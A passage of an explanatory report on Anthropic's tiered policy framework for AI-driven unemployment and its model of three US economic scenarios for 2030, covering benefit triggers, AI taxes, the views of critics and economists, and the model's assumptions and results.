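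The main measure Anthropic suggests in Tier 2 is to make extensions of unemployment benefits automatic and uniform across states. A federal program has extended benefits during downturns since 1970, but it can start late and unevenly across states, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic, which found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

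Unemployment insurance doesn't help graduates who have never had a job. The basic-needs payments would cover them after a period of documented job searching, but only from Tier 2 onward. The evidence of harm so far is strongest for young people in exposed occupations, yet at today's unemployment rate the framework offers them training, job matching and an investment account, but no regular income.

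Tier 3's starting point, "historical peaks" in unemployment, is vague. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* took it to mean more than 25%, the rate in 1933. If only the period since the Second World War counts, the peak is about 15%, in April 2020. The difference between the two thresholds is about 17 million unemployed people. On Gizmodo's reading, even 20% unemployment, the top of Amodei's range, would not reach Tier 3.

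Anthropic expects Tier 3 to require new taxes because governments tax wages more heavily than profits and investment income. Suppose workers get $60 of every $100 of income and pay 30% in tax, while owners of capital get $40 and pay 15%. The government collects $24. If total income grows to $120 but workers' share falls to 45%, the government collects about $26. Revenue rises slightly but falls from 24% to about 22% of total income, while many more people need support.

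### Slowing displacement and the risk of locking in old jobs

Some early measures could do harm if the job losses are permanent. Suppose a tax credit persuades an insurance company to keep 200 claims clerks. If the slump lasts a year, the clerks keep their skills and the company doesn't have to rehire. But if the work never comes back, taxpayers keep paying for jobs nobody needs, and people who have already lost their jobs get nothing from the credit. Anthropic worries that such measures would entrench the link between income and employment just when society may need to loosen it, and it expects to phase some of them out as conditions approach Tier 3.

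Anthropic would make wage insurance larger and longer-lasting in Tier 3, even though it pays only people who find another, lower-paid job. This may be reasonable while many people can still find some work, but it would do little for those who can't.

If disruption reaches Tier 2 levels and exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to slow the rate at which firms replace workers, a surprising position for an AI company. It insists that the rules apply to all firms, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not".

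That is a real problem for any single company, but it also means the commitment requires nothing of Anthropic until a government acts. The framework doesn't specify whether the rules would limit layoffs, require notice or make automation more expensive. It concerns how quickly AI is rolled out and displaces workers, which a government could slow without delaying any new model. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI economics, instead described the position as conditional support for slowing AI development. The timing is also awkward, because millions more people would already be out of work by the time unemployment reached 10%.

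### Amodei on basic income and taxes

In the essay that accompanied the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favored particular policies more strongly than the framework did. He wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and said that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. In the meantime, he favored wage insurance and incentives to avoid layoffs, and thought society should "readily accept" their costs because productivity gains from AI would probably offset them.

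He considers meaning and purpose more important than money in the end, but doesn't think policy can address them directly. Policy can give society time to work them out.

The framework lists taxes on AI use as one candidate among several and states that Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for Tier 3. Some coverage made the tax sound more definite. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opened by reporting that Amodei had called on governments to tax AI companies to fund a basic income, and the headline of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, presented the tax as a firm proposal. Both articles went on to explain that Amodei was describing what might be needed if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor.

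*Anthropic urges US Congress to impose AI transparency rules, industry tax* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Anthropic's co-founders raised a possible tax on their industry in September 2025. A month later the company thought such taxes deserved "serious study", and it was still studying them in June 2026. Amodei has also appealed to AI billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they don't support higher taxes, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" (Axios, *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, 2026).

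### Unemployment as a late signal

Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. Windfall Trust objected in its newsletter that the unemployment rate lags behind the damage and gives only a lower bound on how many people AI has affected, since hiring can weaken while the rate barely changes. It suggested watching hiring and labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) instead.

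The unemployment rate can fall even as the job market worsens, because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. At a rate of 4.3%, about 7.3 million of the 170 million people in the labor force are unemployed. If 3 million of them stop looking, the rate falls to 2.6%.

Anthropic anticipated part of this objection. The framework also advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share. But it sets thresholds only for unemployment, so an automatic rule for extending benefits could respond only to that measure. It doesn't explain what should happen if unemployment stays at 5% while wages fall sharply.

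Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for these measures is mixed. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes one that pays less. If it covered half, a bookkeeper who lost an $80,000 job and took one that paid $50,000 would get $15,000 a year. US research found that wage insurance gets more people into work and can pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining also has a mixed record. Shorter courses that prepare people for particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly, while job recommendation systems have had modest effects. All of these measures depend on employers having jobs to fill, so they are likely to work worst in the severe scenarios. The Economic Futures Research Fund is supposed to produce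 better evidence.

### Responses from the left, the right and economists

Much of the conservative and libertarian criticism concerns AI taxes in general. Days before the framework came out, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) argued for the Tax Foundation in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that the tax code doesn't need an "apocalypse clause". Adam Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* that taxing machines to help workers "gets the economics backward". He thinks investment in AI is more likely to raise workers' pay than to replace them.

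He could well be right about an economy in which AI mostly helps people do their jobs. A worker with better tools produces more, and employers have a reason to pay her more. But Anthropic's framework proposes AI taxes only if unemployment passes historical peaks, and by then his assumption that AI mostly helps workers would have proved wrong. His objection is stronger against people who want the tax now, such as the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who cited Amodei in *Tax the Bots* when he proposed taxing AI instead of labor.

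Some supporters of these taxes want to slow job losses by making computing more expensive, while others want to replace lost tax revenue, according to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*. Korinek and Lockwood's argument is mainly about revenue. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026) reports that McCrory, at Harvard, compared a token tax to taxes on carbon or tobacco, which discourage excessive use. The two aims conflict because a tax that stops firms from automating doesn't raise much money from automation.

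Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to use an AI tax to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, and to adjust the tax rate if revenue falls short. He compared offering only retraining during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons to passengers on the Titanic. Anthropic partly agrees, since Tier 3 includes public investment in work that people may still do better than AI, and Tier 2 offers higher payments to people who take jobs in areas with shortages, such as elder care. Casar would make job creation central and try to prevent the rise in unemployment that would trigger Anthropic's later tiers.

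No major union appears to have published a detailed response to the framework. Anthropic promised to consult workers and unions directly, but no tier includes collective bargaining. The Roosevelt Institute's *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026) called for labor reforms that would let workers shape how AI changes the economy. Workers who could negotiate over their employer's use of AI would have some protection at any unemployment rate, whereas retention credits leave the decision to the employer.

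Some economists would act earlier on public ownership. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) analyzed four AI scenarios in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* and, according to Windfall Trust, recommended that the government buy shares as a policy that makes sense across a range of outcomes. They also favored a limited, modernized version of the program that helps workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Anthropic's October 2025 list included a similar program for automation at about $700 million a year, which would be $700 per worker if a million were displaced.

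The framework has no overall cost estimate, and Windfall Trust complained that the plan ultimately relies on "the government's checkbook". It suggested that Anthropic could show whether the document was a "credible commitment or cheap talk" by sharing equity with the public when it sells shares on the stock market. The company's October pledge of 5% of its shares partly meets this suggestion, but nobody outside the company would have a right to the money.

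## Anthropic's model of three possible US economies in 2030

In June 2026, Anthropic sorted its policy proposals by how high unemployment might go. Three months later, five of its economists published a model of how AI could raise unemployment to those levels. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how US output, pay and jobs would change by the start of 2030 in a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario. It doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios or present them as predictions. Anthropic also turned the model into an online tool where people can enter their own assumptions.

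### Tasks, workers and capital

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's web page for the tool, uses a nurse as an example. AI might take over charting her patients' vital signs and help her draft discharge instructions, but she would still bathe patients herself. She might also get a new task, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients are most urgent.

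Anthropic's model divides workers into two groups. About 62% are knowledge workers, who have management, professional, sales or office jobs and are the only workers whose tasks AI directly affects in the model. The other group includes cooks, electricians and truck drivers. The division is rough. Anthropic's web page mentions nursing as a job displaced programmers might move into, but the model counts healthcare practitioners, the official category that includes registered nurses, as knowledge workers.

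In the model, AI can augment a task, so that a worker gets more done, or automate it, so that capital such as chips and data centers does the work. Automation reduces firms' need for knowledge workers, so they stop replacing people who quit and lay off more workers if that isn't enough. Displaced workers look for other jobs, mostly outside knowledge work, where demand grows as the economy gets richer. Unemployment rises because the search takes time. Automation also increases demand for capital, and because supply can't catch up at once, owners of capital earn a higher return.

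### The productivity formula

Three numbers determine how much AI raises productivity, which here means output from a given amount of labor and capital:

- **m** is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay.
- **d** is the share of instances of those tasks that people or firms actually do with AI. If the task is reviewing contracts, an instance is one review.
- **a** is the productivity gain on each of those instances, on a logarithmic scale. A value of 0.30 means a gain of about 35%, 0.45 means 57%, and 0.80 means that productivity more than doubles.

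The gain for the whole economy is roughly 0.6 × m × d × a, where 0.6 is the share of income that comes from people's work at the start.

| Scenario | m | d | a | Formula | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 13.4% |

The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. As AI makes some tasks cheaper, they take up a smaller share of spending, so further savings on them have less effect. The formula doesn't account for this, so it overshoots in the extreme scenario.

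GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns attract investment. In the extreme scenario, the US has 56% more capital in 2030 than it would have without AI.

Multiplying m by d gives the share of the economy's work that AI does. Anthropic set m at 0.14 for mid-2026, based on observed exposure, and d at 0.10 after looking at government surveys of firms, so AI starts out doing about 1.4% of the work. The values of m and d for 2030 are assumptions, and they raise that share to 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. Over those three and a half years, the share triples in the modest scenario and grows twentyfold in the extreme one.

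Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to get "really, really good" but to spread more slowly than people think, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). In the model, this might mean an m of 0.5 and a d of 0.2. AI would then do 10% of the work, slightly less than in the substantial scenario, even though it would be capable of as much as in the extreme scenario.

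### Who gains

The formula doesn't include the share of AI use that is automation, because a given cost saving raises productivity equally whether AI does a task alone or helps a worker do it. But automation strongly affects who gets paid. Suppose a lawyer reviews a contract for $100 and AI can do it alone for $95. The client saves $5, but the lawyer loses $100. If AI instead helps the lawyer do the review for $95, nearly all of the money still goes to her. Automation makes up 50% of AI use in the modest scenario, 75% in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one.

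New tasks can replace some of the work that knowledge workers lose to AI. Anthropic assumes one new task for every two that AI automates in the modest scenario, one for every four in the substantial scenario and none in the extreme scenario. It cites research that found about one new task for every two automated in the US between 1987 and 2017, so the extreme scenario is a sharp break from the past.

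Workers also do better if they can change occupations quickly. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job move between the two groups. Korinek and colleagues assume that searching outside one's old group is about half as effective as usual in the substantial scenario and a quarter as effective in the extreme one. They reason that switching gets harder when many people are looking at once for jobs that don't exist yet. This seems plausible, but AI hasn't displaced enough people for anyone to measure the effect.

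| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
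| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7% in 1999), but knowledge workers earn about what they would have earned without AI and hold 3.9% fewer jobs than in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, they hold 21.5% fewer jobs, while electricians and cooks get large raises because their labor has become scarce relative to everything else.

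### Why total labor income barely moves in the extreme scenario

Suppose the economy would produce $100 in 2030 without AI, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario it produces $132, but workers get only 45% of that, which is again about $60. Owners of capital get about $73, so they receive almost the entire gain.

AI also changes how the $60 is divided among workers. Knowledge workers would have earned about $37 of it without AI, and they lose 31% of that, or roughly $12. Other workers gain nearly as much.

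Compensating knowledge workers for their $12 loss would take about 9% of the $132 economy, which the paper compares to Social Security and Medicare combined. Owners of capital gain about $33, so they could in principle cover the cost and still be $21 ahead. Clark told NPR that growth this fast would give governments options that are "unimaginable today" and that policymakers should "get ready to spend".

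The calculation leaves out how the government would raise the money. The capital stock in the model grows because owners earn a higher return, so a tax on that return would probably discourage some of the investment behind the $132. The paper also notes that transfers this large in response to new technology have no precedent, and that workers who lost out to Chinese imports mostly weren't compensated.

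### How capital supply and slow wages change the results

Anthropic reports on its web page that average wages rise in all three scenarios, but this result depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the model, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in what capital earns, and average pay in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. If the capital stock grew by only 1%, average pay would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the normal return, it would be 30% higher.

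Korinek and colleagues concede that their number is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. That is reasonable, but local opposition to data centers could slow construction. The scenarios omit this obstacle, among others, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

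How fast pay adjusts determines whether knowledge workers suffer mainly through lower wages or through unemployment. Anthropic assumes that the gap between knowledge workers' actual pay and the pay at which everyone could find work halves each year. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted instantly, knowledge workers would earn 42% less than without AI, but overall unemployment would be only 3.1%. If pay hardly adjusted, they would earn 2.8% more than without AI, and overall unemployment would reach 15.2%.

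Relative to the size of the economy, workers could fare worse than in the extreme scenario. A footnote describes a case that combines the AI progress of the substantial scenario with the disruption of the extreme one and a scarce supply of capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labor income falls, and compensating knowledge workers would use up 84% of the gain in GDP. AI that is just good enough to replace people can be worse for them than much better AI, because it leaves less money to share.

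### What Americans expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the project. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, whether AI would work alone, how much time AI saves, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

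The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. Opinions varied widely, with 39% expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40% thinking it never would.

Running each person's answers through the model gave median results of GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's web page gives less precise figures of 10% and around 5%.

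These estimates come from only 3,259 people, because the calculation requires usable answers about 2030 to all five questions. Morning Consult asked some respondents about 2027 instead, and others answered "not sure" at least once. People with a definite opinion on every question may well think differently from the rest.

The survey is also weaker evidence of what the public expects than the close match suggests. Respondents didn't forecast GDP or unemployment, and the model uses the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't cover, such as the number of new tasks. The question about time savings concerned today's AI, but the model treats the answers as the gain in 2030.

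The measure of AI's abilities is even less reliable. Knowledge workers surveyed about their own jobs gave a median estimate that AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27% of their working hours by 2030, while the list of eight tasks implies 71%. Using 27% would put m at about 0.17, below even the modest scenario.

### Amodei's forecast in the model

Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei warned of. Its overall rate of 11.9% is near the bottom of his range, though the rate among knowledge workers is 17.9%. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports that he has also said AI could push economic growth to roughly 10–15% a year. The extreme scenario's growth rate of 15.4% is just above that range.

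For Amodei's unemployment forecast to come true in the model, AI would have to do almost half of today's knowledge work by January 2030, 90% of it without a worker, and create no new tasks for people. Pay would also have to adjust slowly. If it adjusted instantly, knowledge workers would lose 42% of their pay, but his unemployment forecast would still be wrong.

The model can't directly test his claim about entry-level jobs because it doesn't distinguish workers by age or seniority. If a quarter of knowledge jobs are entry-level, the losses in the substantial scenario would equal at most 16% of entry-level jobs, far short of the half he predicted. Losses in the extreme scenario are large enough to reach half. Because the model leaves out age, it also can't reproduce the clearest warning sign in the current data, the weak employment of young people in exposed occupations.

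Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, who co-authored the model, accepts that AI could cause a drastic acceleration if it starts to automate innovation, but not as soon or on the scale that his boss, Amodei, has forecast. The magazine described Anthropic as "straddling two positions". Current unemployment data can't settle the disagreement, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI improves, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity. These are better early signals than the unemployment rate.

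### Objections from reviewers and outside economists

Eighteen outside economists, including the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, commented on a draft. Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. The authors responded to some objections by changing the model so that the return on capital can rise and the two groups of workers have separate wages. Anthropic agrees that many of the remaining objections identify real limitations and plans to address many of them in later versions.

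One major omission is consumer demand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, pointed out that the model calculates GDP without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy what the economy produces. If laid-off accountants stop eating out, restaurants lay off cooks, and the cooks spend less too. In the extreme scenario, this could add considerably to unemployment. Some reviewers pointed out that the model also omits the extra demand from building data centers, which would have the opposite effect.

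The model also doesn't follow individuals. A displaced programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, although research cited in the paper shows that displaced workers typically take pay cuts of 10–20% when they find new jobs. The model therefore probably underestimates the cost to people who switch.

The large raises for electricians and cooks depend on another simplification, which is that the model doesn't allow for rapid progress in robotics. This is the main reason it stops at 2030. If robots could do physical work, displaced knowledge workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

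More than one reviewer thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, AI helps research mainly by enlarging the economy, and with it the research budget. Even in the extreme scenario, this leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Anthropic thinks that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model accounts for self-improvement through the large gain per task. The paper describes its estimate of the research effect as likely a lower bound.

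Other models produce faster growth from similar amounts of automation. AI automates 27% of the work in Anthropic's extreme scenario. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) discusses a model from the research group Epoch AI in which growth exceeds 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated.

Some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. Anthropic assumes in all three scenarios that when a task gets 10% cheaper, people buy only about 5% more of it. The Jevons paradox would require them to buy more than about 10% more. Anthropic acknowledges that published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so the assumption deserves more attention than it gets in the scenarios.

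Reviewers disagreed about the range of scenarios too. Some considered the extreme one a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what is already visible in the data. Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, and Alex Imas argued that growth above 10% is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They are optimistic about what AI will be able to do but doubt that new abilities will turn into output that quickly.

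According to Nolan, Moll thinks explosive growth would require AI to spread much faster than past technologies and to start automating research. People would also have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, total demand would have to absorb the extra output, and no major cyber incident could undermine trust and investment. Nolan added that the share of businesses paying for AI, as measured by the payments company Ramp, rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%. That figure is weak evidence about d, though, because a firm that already pays for AI can use it for many more tasks without changing the share.

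Co-author Charles Jones had also expected a slower path. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), which he finished before Anthropic approached him about a job, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI writes software instantly but people still have to test the product and get it approved, those steps limit how fast the company can grow. He thought growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the weak links, but he expected that to take decades. Even the substantial scenario, with 5.4% growth by 2030, is fast by that standard.

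The scenarios also exclude catastrophes. Gizmodo mocked Anthropic for leaving out the outcome in which everybody dies, and three of the company's own researchers had warned that same week that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. The omission is reasonable in a labor-market model, but it is another reason not to treat the extreme scenario as the worst case.
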